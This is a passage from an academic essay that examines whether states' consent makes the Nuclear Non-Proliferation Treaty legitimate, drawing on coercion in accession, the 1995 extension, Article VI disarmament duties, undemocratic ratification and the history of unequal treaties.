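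Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Few states have said so explicitly what they wanted in return for joining the NPT, or lost it so completely. But Russia's breach doesn't obviously release Ukraine from the treaty. Ukraine also made its promise to more than 180 other parties, most of which had no part in the memorandum and have not attacked Ukraine. Ukraine has an overwhelming complaint against Russia, but Poland or Moldova could still reasonably ask it not to build a bomb.

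### Refusers and latecomers

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. So refusal was possible, but easier for some states than for others. Pakistan was useful to the United States after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the United States kept up military aid until 1990 despite Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Carter administration exempted India from sanctions. A state without such protection could not infer much from their example about its own freedom to refuse.

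The end of the Cold War made it harder to stay out of the treaty. Craig and colleagues count 28 states that joined between 1980 and 1989 and 51 that joined in the 1990s. Many of the later group were new states from the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, but Argentina, Chile and Brazil also joined. The Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales gave three reasons why his country accepted the treaty in 1995: only one dominant power remained, that power had made the treaty practically mandatory, and it had put "strong pressure" on Argentina. A historian of Brazilian nuclear policy similarly attributes Brazil's accession in 1998 to international pressure and the hope of closer relations with Washington.

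Verdier, by contrast, writes that, apart perhaps from some former Soviet republics, the states that joined in the 1990s received no rewards or threats beyond those in the treaty or implied by it. Carasales was in a good position to know about Argentina, so Verdier's claim seems too broad. But Argentina and Brazil had already agreed in 1991, on equal terms, to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, so the pressure did not make them give up the bomb. They later accepted the NPT, which let five other states keep their weapons and which Brazil had long rejected as unjust and discriminatory.

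### Coercing some states to win the consent of others

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) offer a single theory to explain both the states that joined willingly and those that joined under pressure. They argue that the superpowers colluded like members of a cartel, coercing some states into giving up nuclear weapons. Coercion takes substantial resources, so the superpowers could sustain it only if most states complied voluntarily, and the treaty's bargain gave those states a reason to. Coe and Vaynman find support for this in the history of the negotiations and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

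The theory explains Sweden well. A state can safely renounce the bomb if it expects the superpowers to stop its rivals from building one, so the coercion of those rivals is part of what it gets for its consent. Its own agreement may be free. But the large number of willing members does not prove that the treaty is legitimate towards everyone, since some were willing partly because they expected others to be coerced.

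In the forum introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that Coe and Vaynman's account neglects the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany and to the point at which each superpower could destroy the other, which he says forced both to stabilise Europe. His argument mainly changes the explanation of why the superpowers cooperated, and has less bearing on the position of the states they pressured. Petrovics (2026) argues that nuclear cooperation between the great powers has broken down. If so, states that joined the treaty because they expected the great powers to restrain their neighbours are losing part of what they relied on.

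Verdier tested who ratified and when. He used a Cox model, which estimates how a condition changes the rate at which states that have not yet ratified go on to do so. His preferred version covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified. The main results were:

- A lasting military rivalry with another state lowered the rate by 41%.
- A defence guarantee from a superpower raised it by 71%, outside the Rio Pact, the alliance between the United States and Latin American countries.
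- Membership of the Rio Pact lowered it by 57%.
- The rate was 131% higher in 1991–2002.
- Larger and richer countries ratified more slowly.
- American aid made little difference, and the number of states that had already joined made none that he could detect.

The states slowest to ratify were therefore those for which renouncing the bomb was most dangerous and those that could most easily have afforded one. That fits the idea that most early members gave up little. The result for guarantees is less robust, because it appeared only after Verdier controlled for the Rio Pact, and he cannot readily explain why Latin America was different.

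The result also doesn't show whether protected states joined freely. A guarantee can make a state feel safe without a bomb, but it can also let the protector pressure that state by threatening to withdraw protection. Gerzhoy's evidence suggests that the guarantee to West Germany did both.

In Verdier's account, the superpowers also deliberately made staying out of the treaty worse, for example by refusing to sell nuclear fuel and technology. Until 1977 they had a practical monopoly on the fuel, and they demanded the same full safeguards from buyers outside the treaty as from members. This is a form of go-it-alone power. A state that had hoped to build reactors without joining had to accept much the same inspections anyway, so it gave up less by signing than it would have if the old terms had still been available.

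### The permanent extension of 1995

The treaty's twenty-five-year term ended in 1995. Article X let a majority of the parties decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Unlike an amendment, this decision would bind every party.

The United States wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely and without conditions. Indonesia wanted renewable terms of twenty-five years, Nigeria wanted a single fixed term, and Venezuela wanted only five years. Mexico and Egypt also opposed the American proposal. Indonesia argued that an indefinite extension would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots.

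Only 84 of 140 parties had attended the previous review conference in 1990, and American officials thought that most of the absentees would support the United States if they came. The US proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small states had missions, and encouraged Pacific microstates to join the treaty in time to vote. The US Department of Energy paid for a representative of Palau to fly in. In the end, 174 states took part. None of this was coercion, and getting more small states to attend is hard to criticise in itself, but American effort partly explains the size of the majority.

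Other methods look more like pressure. Shortly before the conference, the US secretary of state recalled that American aid had saved Mexico's economy from collapse, and the head of the American arms control agency remarked, "This is not one we'll forget about." President Clinton sent tough messages to Mexico and Egypt. Venezuela dropped its opposition, and its ambassador resigned in protest, blaming pressure on his country. American officials reportedly hinted to other countries that the vote could affect nuclear cooperation and perhaps trade.

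The Canadian ambassador, Christopher Westdal, who campaigned for the extension, accepted that powerful countries had applied pressure but called it "simply wrong" to explain the result by a massive display of power. Craig and colleagues point out that Westdal, as an ally working for the American side, would have felt little of that pressure himself. But he has a point, because several states had their own reasons to support the extension. Italy, which had opposed an unlimited term in the 1960s, now thought the spread of nuclear weapons was a greater danger than the arms race. South Africa had recently dismantled its own arsenal. One of its delegates asked how a country could avoid seeming to have caved in when it already held the view Washington wanted it to take. It is just as hard for an outside observer to tell whether such a country agreed or merely complied.

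The resisters had little to gain by holding out, since the United States held that if the conference failed to agree, the treaty would continue until the parties decided otherwise. Once it was clear that the United States would win a vote, the resisters stopped objecting, and the conference adopted the extension by consensus on 11 May. As with the veto at San Francisco, the final agreement does not show how many states would have preferred something else.

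In return, the non-nuclear states received a package that strengthened the review conferences, set out aims such as a ban on nuclear tests and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals, and called for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Many scholars regard this as a real compromise, but Craig and colleagues think it mainly saved face, because none of its disarmament pledges was binding and the non-nuclear states had given up their only leverage.

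Later events support the second view. Switzerland said it expected treaties banning nuclear tests and the production of material for weapons to be in force by 2000, but neither is in force. Still, Craig and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether a harder line would have produced more disarmament.

The extension was procedurally sound, because its opponents had accepted majority decision when they joined the treaty. But the states that had demanded a limited term wanted to keep their leverage over disarmament, and when they consented in 1968 they can hardly have agreed to be pressed into giving it up.

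### What Article VI obliges the nuclear powers to do

The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes the NPT as a "grand bargain" in which non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to nuclear energy and a pledge of disarmament. If that is right, their consent was morally conditional, even if they attached no legal conditions. Suppose a lodger accepted a high rent because her landlady promised to mend the roof. If the roof still leaks years later, the landlady cannot answer complaints about the rent by pointing to the signed agreement.

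Article VI requires only good-faith negotiations. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ went further, holding unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith *and bring them to a conclusion*. Advisory opinions are not binding, however, and the General Assembly had asked the Court about the threat or use of nuclear weapons, not about Article VI. In 2016 the Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' disarmament case against Britain, finding that no legal dispute had existed between them when the case began, so it never ruled on whether Britain had met its disarmament obligations.

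The international lawyer Shirley Scott has argued that powerful states reneged on the political compacts surrounding several major treaties, including the NPT. This charge doesn't depend on the exact wording of Article VI, because a compact can include terms that both sides understood but did not write down. The Swiss memorandum is good evidence that some states thought they were agreeing to a temporary inequality. But states can easily remember unwritten terms differently. The superpowers had refused to put a timetable in the treaty, so the non-nuclear states knew in 1968 that they would not get one.

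Even a proven violation would not automatically release any party from its obligations. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties can then suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty only between itself and the violator. Any other party can suspend its obligations towards all parties only if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's breach radically changes every party's position.

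This last rule seems designed for arms control, since one state's secret bomb would change the position of all its neighbours. It fits a failure to negotiate less well, because the five nuclear states had their weapons before the treaty existed, and keeping them leaves other states in roughly the same position. A state that suspended its promise not to build a bomb would also endanger mainly its neighbours, who have not broken the treaty. So Article VI gives non-nuclear states strong grounds for complaint but weak legal grounds for setting aside their own obligations.

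### The record in 2026

The May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail, but the failures had different causes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a conference on the Middle Eastern zone that had been part of the 1995 package, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball 2026) reports that the 2026 conference broke down mainly over a sentence about Iran, which had joined the treaty under the Shah. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about Article VI.

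The drafts are better evidence. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. According to the United Nations, the deleted or weakened passages included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Sethi and Samudra (2026) add in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that a promise made in 2000 to eliminate the arsenals remained only as something the conference recalled, with a qualification. Earlier drafts would also have required the five states to present reports for discussion in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the last draft required this only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary".

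In their defence, the nuclear-weapon states can point to the fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now, mostly because of American and Russian reductions. At the 2026 conference, the American delegate accepted that all five states have duties under Article VI and said Washington had proposed multilateral talks on arms control. Russia had offered to respect the limits of New START, its last arms treaty with the United States, for another year. China said the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its special responsibility onto others. In a joint statement, the United States, Britain and France encouraged talks among all five on transparency and reducing risks.

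The reductions are the best part of this defence because they show that the promise was not empty, but they are weaker evidence about the present. New START expired in February 2026, leaving no agreed limits on the two largest arsenals for the first time since 1972. The Quincy Institute puts the cost of the American modernisation programme at nearly $2 trillion, and Sethi and Samudra write that China has been adding about a hundred warheads a year since 2023. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concludes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. He campaigns for arms control, but it is hard to see what negotiations the five could cite in reply, and offering talks that the other side has predictable reasons to refuse is not much of an effort.

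The five nuclear-weapon states also argue that disarmament depends on the security environment. This is partly true, since no government will disarm while its main rival is building more weapons, but the five do much to create that environment themselves. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six non-nuclear states including Ireland and Mexico, objected at the conference that such conditions let the nuclear powers decide when they have to meet their own obligation.

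The treaty has done better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than at disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Non-nuclear states therefore received much of what they joined for, including their neighbours' restraint and access to nuclear energy. This is a good reason for them to stay in the treaty, but a weaker reason to say they have no complaint about the nuclear states' failure to keep their promise on disarmament.

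### How much of the consent was free

The record supports only a rough estimate of the share of states that joined the NPT freely. The treaty has about 186 non-nuclear parties. The studies by Gerzhoy, Verdier, and Craig and colleagues name perhaps a dozen that joined or gave up nuclear plans after direct pressure or special payment. Leaving out China and France, 49 states joined in the 1990s, about a quarter of the present total, and some of these probably felt undocumented pressure. For most of the rest, there is no sign of coercion. That is partly because historians study states that had nuclear programmes, so the lack of such evidence for Senegal or Bolivia is weaker support for free consent than it might seem.

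Counting states also makes the consent look freer than it was, because most of the states that joined willingly gave up a weapon they did not want and could not have built. The states that were pressed to join include West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil, for which giving up the weapon or accepting the unequal terms was a much greater sacrifice. Premise 1 is therefore true of most parties but doubtful for several of those that had the most to lose.

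The consent of nearly all of them was also conditional to some degree. Some were relying on the great powers to restrain their neighbours, and many on the nuclear powers to disarm. States' consent also changed over time. Mexico helped to write the treaty in 1967, came under American pressure to make it permanent in 1995, and in 2026 was still asking the nuclear powers to keep their promise to disarm. Its ratification is good evidence that it freely accepted a treaty lasting twenty-five years, but much weaker evidence that it freely accepted a permanent one.

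## Whether a government can consent for its people and their successors

Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 under martial law. South Korea ratified it in 1975 under Park Chung-hee, a general who had taken power in a coup. Even if both governments acted willingly, their citizens had little chance to object. Premise 2 of the argument from consent is that governments had the authority to agree on behalf of their peoples. This authority gets little scrutiny under the law of treaties, but anyone who cites a state's signature as a moral justification has to examine it.

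### Governments that do not answer to their people

The main objection comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan (2004), who argues in *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System* that the system's legitimacy depends on justice and that states' consent cannot provide it. He thinks states matter morally only because they serve human beings, so whether a state's agreement deserves respect depends on how the state treats its people.

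Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, apply this to bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' human rights. They argue that such a state is itself illegitimate, so when it consents to an institution "there is no legitimacy to transfer". The same reasoning applies to the NPT. If a dictator promises that his country will never build nuclear weapons, his people can reasonably ask what entitled him to make that promise for them.

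The promise may still have been good for them. A free electorate might have welcomed the same treaty, and people who live under a dictator may well be safer if he has no nuclear weapons. But neither point shows that the people consented.

A later government can sometimes supply the consent that was missing. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, when most of its people could not vote. In 1994 they elected a government that supported extending the treaty permanently the next year. That support is much better evidence of their agreement than the original accession.

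Premise 2 also fails for different states than premise 1 does. Argentina and Brazil had elected governments when they joined under pressure. Peru and Bolivia, which joined in 1970 without apparent pressure, both had military governments. So fewer states gave consent that was both free and representative than one would count by excluding only those that joined under pressure.

### Citizens who never signed anything

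Even an elected government's consent is not the consent of each citizen. Van Rooyen's doctoral thesis, *The Legitimacy of International Law* (2019), treats a state's consent as consent by proxy, which counts only if the citizens have authorised the state to give it. Hardly any citizens have done so explicitly. Most people are born into their state, and nobody asks them to sign anything like a power of attorney.

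Van Rooyen thinks democratic elections can provide the authority instead. Voters choose representatives to use their own judgement rather than follow exact instructions, so a treaty can bind a citizen who voted against the party that ratified it. It binds her because she had a fair share in choosing who would decide, even though she never agreed to the treaty herself.

For this to work, elections have to meet three conditions, which Van Rooyen takes from Christiano: the state needs liberal democratic institutions for making majority decisions, it must represent its minorities adequately, and its foreign policy must be under some form of democratic control. Many democracies do badly on the third, because diplomats often work in secret and voters pay less attention to foreign affairs. A democracy can also represent its minorities poorly. If a majority keeps approving uranium mines on an indigenous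 people's land, the government's signature on a treaty promoting nuclear trade is weak evidence that those people accepted the treaty.

Buchanan and Keohane add that the voter's influence shrinks with each step of delegation. She elects a legislature, which supports a government, which sends a delegate to an international board, which employs officials to apply the rules. At some point she has control only in name. This is a serious problem for an institution that keeps making new rules, but a smaller one for a treaty whose main duties parliament can read in advance. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, so its parliament had years to debate a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

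### Consent as a right to refuse

The international lawyer Samantha Besson accepts much of this criticism but still thinks that state consent should be central to international law. In *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), she starts from the fact that states disagree about what the law should be, even when they argue in good faith, but often need a common rule anyway. In her view, a rule has authority mainly because it helps states act together despite their disagreement, not because they consented to it.

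For Besson, consent allows an exception. A democratic state that refuses a treaty has no moral duty to follow it, even if the treaty rightly binds others. She defends this exception on democratic grounds. There is no world parliament in which everyone has an equal vote, and she doubts that there should be one. For now, people can have an equal voice in international law only through their own states, so she thinks each democratic state should have an equal right to refuse a treaty.

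According to Besson, this consent must be free, fair and informed. Fairness requires procedures that give states equal participation and equal votes. The NPT does poorly on fairness, because two governments wrote most of the text before the others could bargain over it. The officials who mistook investment treaties for harmless tokens of goodwill did not give informed consent.

On her account, a defect in consent does not release a state that signed under pressure, because consent was never the source of the treaty's authority. The state loses the benefit of the exception, and a treaty that has authority on other grounds still binds it. This is odd, and it seems harsh towards a democracy that would have refused if nobody had threatened it. Treating such a state as if it had refused would fit her concern for equality better.

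Besson's defence of consent therefore offers limited support for unequal treaties. It gives a democracy a good reason for staying out of a treaty, but once the democracy has joined, its signature only confirms a duty that must have another source. *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law* (2023) gives a similar account, in which consent contributes to the law's legitimacy without justifying it. Its test for a duty to obey, which resembles Raz's, is whether states achieve justice better by following the law than by acting on their own judgement. Consent is valuable when it tends to produce such laws, and in a few cases also in itself, as an expression of trust in the international community. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, likewise argues that what international law achieves can give it some legitimacy, even if states did not agree to it in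 free and fair conditions.

On these views, ratification is best understood as evidence about a treaty's terms. A government that can refuse will often reject terms that would hurt its country, so wide acceptance of a treaty is some reason to think its terms are good. The evidence is stronger when the government answers to its people and had a decent alternative to signing. It is weak when a dictator signed, or when staying out had become worse than the situation before the treaty.

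### Iran and the treaty it inherited

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, who did not hold free elections. The government brought in by the 1979 revolution rejected much of what he stood for, but it has kept Iran in the treaty despite calls at home to withdraw.

In law the party to a treaty is the state, so a new government takes over the old one's treaties. The ICJ applied this rule to a 1977 treaty in which the communist governments of Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams on the Danube. After communism fell, Hungary tried to end the treaty, arguing in part that political conditions had changed completely. The Court held in 1997 that the treaty was still in force, because the earlier political conditions had not been an essential basis of the parties' consent.

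The practical case for this rule is strong. If a new government could drop any treaty it disliked, states could rely on a promise only for as long as they expected the other side's leaders to last. An unstable country would struggle to find treaty partners. States would also have to agree on which changes of leadership were large enough to count, and they would probably disagree in the cases that mattered.

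A new government also has a moral reason to keep its predecessor's promise, because people in other countries have acted on it. Suppose a state gives up a weapons programme because its neighbour has done the same. If the neighbour's government falls and its successor starts building a bomb, the first state faces a danger that it would otherwise have prepared for. Its people did not choose the neighbour's old regime and should not have to suffer for its defects. Protecting them is a good reason to keep the promise, but it does not show that the people who inherited the treaty accepted its terms.

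The legal rule also goes further than this moral reason, since it keeps a treaty in force even if nobody has relied on it. But it makes an exception for new states. A former colony can generally choose whether to take on treaties that the colonial power had applied to its territory, though human rights treaties usually bind it either way, as Besson notes. The colonised people had no say in those treaties, but people under a dictator of their own nationality have no say in their country's treaties either. The law treats the two cases differently mostly for convenience, because states can easily tell when a colony has become independent but would argue about which revolutions deserve a fresh start.

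Iran's present rulers have a further reason to comply with the treaty, since they claim its benefits. They assert a right to peaceful nuclear energy and accuse the nuclear powers of breaking Article VI, so they cannot easily dismiss the treaty as the Shah's commitment alone. But an unelected council decides who may stand in Iran's elections, so on Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning this government is no more able to consent for Iranians than the Shah was. Iranians may owe it to their neighbours not to build a bomb, but no representative Iranian government has ever accepted that five other states may keep their nuclear weapons.

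It also matters who cites the Shah's ratification. The United States and Britain helped organise the 1953 coup that overthrew Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and strengthened the Shah's hold on power. When they tell Iranians that their country agreed to the NPT, they rely on a commitment made by a ruler they helped keep in power. Kuwait had no part in the coup and can ask Iran to keep its promise without the same embarrassment.

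### People not yet born

Roughly half of the people now alive were born after the parties made the NPT permanent in 1995. Neither they nor anyone born later could have had a say in that decision, even by voting for a government that took part in it.

People inherit treaties they never chose, just as they inherit constitutions and borders. But citizens can usually amend their constitution without another country's approval, while any nuclear-weapon state can veto changes to the NPT that citizens of a non-nuclear-weapon state want.

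Guzman (2012) argues in *Against Consent* that requiring every state's agreement strongly favours the status quo, because only changes that benefit every affected state can pass. He adds that if a rule no longer serves most states, a minority can keep it in place by refusing to change it. So requiring consent can protect a country deciding whether to join a treaty, but can also prevent later generations in that country from getting better terms.

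Buchanan and Keohane think an institution should be strongly presumed illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights keep consenting to it, and suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties that create such institutions. The drawback for an arms treaty is that states might arm themselves in case it lapses. If the NPT were due to expire in 2045, a state that did not trust its neighbour might start preparing for a bomb in 2040. The people born under the treaty would then have a vote on it but might be less safe. A better arrangement would keep the ban on new nuclear arsenals in force while requiring the parties to renegotiate the other terms once a generation.

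Successors inherit a treaty's protection along with its duties. A Swede born in 2000 inherited her country's promise not to build nuclear weapons, but also a Europe in which Germany had made the same promise. That is a good reason for her to support the treaty and for Sweden to keep it, but it doesn't show that she has accepted the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states. Because the treaty is permanent, it never requires anyone to ask her whether she does.

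### Discounting a signature and discounting a refusal

If the consent of undemocratic governments counts for less, stronger states might use this as an excuse to ignore weaker ones. Besson argues that equal consent gives small states a way to resist domination by large ones. Some defenders of the consent requirement go further, saying it protects the rights of individuals in weak countries better than imposing liberal rules without consent would. A bad government's refusal may at least keep out a foreign power that cares even less about the country's people.

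Buchanan and Keohane reply that this protection also gives tyrannies a veto. They add that weak states are the majority in multilateral institutions, and that powerful states threaten them more by acting outside those institutions than within them. This is a fair point about bodies where each state has one vote, but it is less reassuring where powerful states have special powers, as they do in the Security Council and in amending the NPT.

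The requirement of consent protects strong states too. In Guzman's example, a state upriver is legally free to pollute the water unless it has agreed not to, so the state downstream has to persuade or pay it to stop. If the upriver state is the larger one, it can keep polluting the smaller one's water by refusing a treaty.

Still, powerful states could use the claim that a government doesn't represent its people as a pretext, because no neutral body decides which governments do. Powerful states would largely make that judgement themselves, and they have been inconsistent. The United States accepted the Shah's signature and pressed South Korea's military government to keep its nuclear promises, without asking whether Iranians or Koreans had authorised these commitments. Even if states judged honestly, institutions that answer only to democracies may neglect the world's worst-off people, because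 democracies tend to be richer than other states, as Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge.

Much of the danger comes from treating an undemocratic government's signature and its refusal alike. A caretaker who has no right to sell a house may still refuse to let strangers into it. Similarly, a government may lack the authority to give up its people's complaints about a treaty and still be entitled to keep the country out of one. Besson does not make this distinction, since she lets only democracies invoke their refusal. This leaves small undemocratic countries exposed to whoever decides that a rule is justified on independent grounds.

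Smaller peoples would benefit more if the treaty stayed valid but their government's signature did not count as their consent. The stronger state could not use the other government's defects to escape its own promises. It would lose only the ability to answer complaints about the terms by pointing to the signature. A government's right to refuse treaties would still need limits. A government that rejects a ban on torture is not protecting its people from outsiders, and they gain nothing from its refusal.

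## Unequal terms as an objection in their own right

According to premise 3 of the argument from consent, if a state joined a treaty under no pressure, after an elected parliament had debated every clause, it has no complaint about the terms, however unequal. International lawyers discussed a related question for three centuries under the name "unequal treaties". Most concluded that a treaty with unequal terms still binds, which leaves open whether the terms are fair.

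### Gifts and bad bargains

Li (2016), in *Equal or Unequal*, traces the idea of an unequal treaty to Grotius, who called a treaty unequal if it did not give both sides equal advantages. Pufendorf, Wolff and Vattel used nearly the same test in the century and a half after him. Wolff counted a treaty as unequal if the parties did not promise each other the same things or equivalents. But he held that even an unfair treaty is valid as long as there was no defect in how the parties agreed to it.

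Grotius counted some treaties that favoured the weaker side as unequal. Suppose a strong state promises to defend a weak one and asks for nothing back. The treaty is unequal, but the strong state chose to make a gift, and its consent fully answers any objection it might later raise. So premise 3 is true of some unequal treaties. A critic has to explain how other unequal treaties differ from gifts.

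### Ports, courts and customs duties

The nineteenth-century treaties that made the phrase "unequal treaties" notorious favoured the stronger side. *What Happened to Unequal Treaties?* (Craven, 2005) describes terms that hardly varied between China, Japan and Siam. Each country opened certain ports to foreign trade and fixed its import duties, at 5 per cent in China and 3 per cent in Siam. Each also exempted foreigners from its courts, so that they answered only to their own consuls. Most of the treaties had a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave each foreign power whatever privileges any other obtained, and none had a time limit. The Western states gave almost nothing comparable in return, and Chinese consuls, for example, could not try Chinese merchants in London.

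Some of these treaties resulted from war. Britain obtained the Treaty of Nanking in 1842 by winning the First Opium War, and the Treaty of Tientsin in 1858 during the Second. But Li notes that Japan and Siam had not gone to war with any Western state when they signed theirs.

Craven's account makes their consent look less free than this suggests. Both governments had seen what happened to China, and Western negotiators often arrived with warships. Townsend Harris, the American who negotiated a treaty with Japan in 1858, relied on the prospect that Britain would use force if Japan conceded nothing. In 1854 the Japanese offered a treaty to a British admiral, James Stirling, because they mistakenly thought his squadron had come to get one. He had apparently come to ask them to stay neutral in Britain's war with Russia. Stirling's treaty would pass a test that rules out only demands backed by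 threats, although the Japanese plainly offered it out of fear.

Craven identifies three separate complaints that critics made about the treaties: the stronger states had used coercion, the terms gave nearly all the rights to one side, and the weaker state was left in a lasting position of inferiority, without control of its own courts and customs. A treaty could justify any one of these complaints without the others. Under most-favoured-nation clauses, for example, a state that had never fought China could enjoy privileges that Britain had won by war. In 1929 the lawyer George Keeton claimed that most of China's nineteenth-century treaties, apart from those with Britain, France and Japan, would count as freely made. Even if he was right, a Chinese court still could not try a Norwegian for a theft in Shanghai.

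### China's attempt to end its treaty with Belgium

China's 1865 treaty with Belgium gave Belgians the usual consular courts and a special tariff. It had no end date, and under Article 46 only Belgium could propose changes. When China tried to end the treaty in 1926, Belgium relied on Article 46. China replied that the article was a striking symbol of the treaty's inequality, and that the real issue was equal treatment between the two countries. The NPT's amendment rule is milder, since any party can propose a change.

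Li points out that China could have complained of military coercion but mostly attacked the terms. This choice made sense in 1926, when lawyers still considered coerced treaties binding.

Belgium took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ. In January 1927 the Court's president ordered interim measures to protect Belgian rights. China refused to take part, arguing that the matter belonged before the League's Assembly, which could advise members to reconsider treaties that had become inapplicable. The two governments then reopened negotiations, so the Court never decided the case. Li regards this as the only chance an international court has had to decide whether unequal terms alone can invalidate a treaty.

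### What the Vienna Convention left out

The doctrine gained more support after the Second World War. Soviet jurists held that the duty to keep treaties (*pacta sunt servanda*) did not extend to "annexationist and enslaving agreements". Former colonies asked the drafters of the Vienna Convention to make unequal treaties an exception to this duty, but the drafters refused.

Li explains what the convention covers by dividing inequality into two kinds. Procedural inequality concerns how a state's agreement was obtained, and substantive inequality concerns what it agreed to. The articles on coerced negotiators and on armed force deal with procedural inequality. The convention also voids any treaty that conflicts with a few fundamental rules, such as the ban on genocide, but no article voids a treaty because one side got much more than the other.

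Article 62 comes closest. It lets a state leave a treaty after an unforeseen change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change has radically transformed the duties still to be performed. This could help a state whose fair bargain later became unfair, but not one whose treaty was one-sided from the start.

One reason for leaving out substantive inequality is that nobody has a good way to measure it. States rarely exchange like for like. Li compares a treaty to trading an apple for a banana, and some of what one side gives may not appear in the text. The jurist Lucius Caflisch, quoted by Craven, adds that an imbalance in one treaty may offset an opposite one in another. The NPT is hard to assess for similar reasons. Senegal and West Germany made the same promise, but West Germany gave up far more by making it.

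Lawyers also feared that states could use the doctrine to escape almost any treaty. Governments did use the label freely. In the late 1960s, China counted the NPT among the unequal treaties, although the treaty put China in the privileged class because it had tested a bomb in 1964. China joined the treaty in 1992. It may have objected on principle, but its example shows how hard it would be for a court to apply the doctrine.

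Both difficulties are good reasons not to make unequal treaties void, but they give little reason to think the terms are fair. The problem of measurement also matters less in extreme cases. Even without precise measurement, it is clear that China got a bad deal when it gave up jurisdiction over foreigners and got no similar right abroad.

Li would allow one narrow exception to the rule that unequal terms leave a treaty valid. A state could challenge a treaty, even one it signed without coercion, if the terms severely impaired its existence as an independent sovereign. Li's examples are treaties that cede territory or restrict a state's jurisdiction over its own land. Lawyers generally regard the Vienna Convention's list of grounds for challenging a treaty as complete, so Li is proposing new law. The exception as it stands would cover too much, because states sometimes give up land willingly,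 as Russia did when it sold Alaska to the United States in 1867. It would probably not cover the NPT, since most states remain independent without nuclear weapons.

Li also defends the UN Charter against the charge, made by Shirley Scott among others, that it is an unequal treaty. Li argues that its members accepted the inequality voluntarily, so they cannot now use it to challenge the treaty's validity. This argument applies premise 3 only to validity, and in that limited form the premise is plausible.

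### Why the doctrine faded

Craven considers two common explanations for the doctrine's disappearance. One is that every treaty is unequal in some way, so the idea is useless. The other is that the ban on coerced treaties solved the problem. He points out that these explanations conflict, because the first implies that inequality has no legal remedy and the second implies that states have already adopted one.

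His own explanation is that lawyers changed the meaning of the concepts on which China, Japan and Siam had based their complaints. Some nineteenth-century jurists thought that sovereignty included rights a state could not lose. By the 1920s lawyers increasingly treated it as whatever freedom a state had left after its legal commitments. On that view, a state that gave up control of its courts had merely exercised its sovereignty. Lawyers also stopped requiring reciprocity, partly because they wanted a single body of law for all treaties, including those, such as the Genocide Convention, in which states pursue a common aim rather than trade favours.

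The British jurist James Brierly left the problem of treaties that had become oppressive to politics. He thought states should be willing to revise such treaties, but that the law had to uphold them in the meantime. Craven objects that this choice was itself political, because a powerful state can get out of an agreement that a weak one has to keep.

Craven's history is persuasive. Lawyers mostly decided that treaty law was the wrong place to deal with complaints about unequal terms, rather than studying the complaints and finding them mistaken. So a defender of premise 3 cannot use the doctrine's disappearance as evidence that free agreement makes unequal terms fair.

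### How the old treaties ended

Most of the nineteenth-century treaties ended when the privileged states agreed to end them. Japan renegotiated its treaties in the 1890s, after decades of reforms on Western lines. Britain gave up its consular courts in Siam in 1909, the year Siam ceded several Malay territories to it. The United States followed in 1920, but kept the right to reclaim jurisdiction until Siam's new legal codes had been in force for five years.

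China had to wait longer. In treaties of 1902 and 1903, Britain, the United States and Japan made Chinese legal reform a condition for giving up their courts in China. The Washington Conference of 1922 led to a commission to examine China's progress, which reported in 1926 that it could not yet recommend giving up the courts. The peace treaties after the First World War made Austria and Hungary renounce their rights in China. Britain and the United States kept their courts until 1943. By then Japan occupied much of China, so the courts were of little use to them.

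This record is discouraging for anyone who expects politics to correct unfair terms. The correction came about a century after Nanking, and mainly when the weaker state had grown stronger or the privilege had lost its value. The privileged states also judged whether China and Siam had met the conditions for equality. The nuclear-weapon states are in a similar position when they say disarmament must wait for a better security environment.

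### Exploitation that benefits both sides

Philosophers have studied unequal terms mostly under the heading of exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a person can be exploited even if she accepts the deal voluntarily and benefits from it.

In an English case of 1903, the master of the *Port Caledonia*, a ship in danger in bad weather, asked a tug for help. The tug's master refused to throw a rope for less than a thousand pounds. The ship's master agreed, but the court later reduced the payment to two hundred pounds. The original price was unfair even though the tug had not caused the storm and the ship's master was much better off promising the money than losing his ship.

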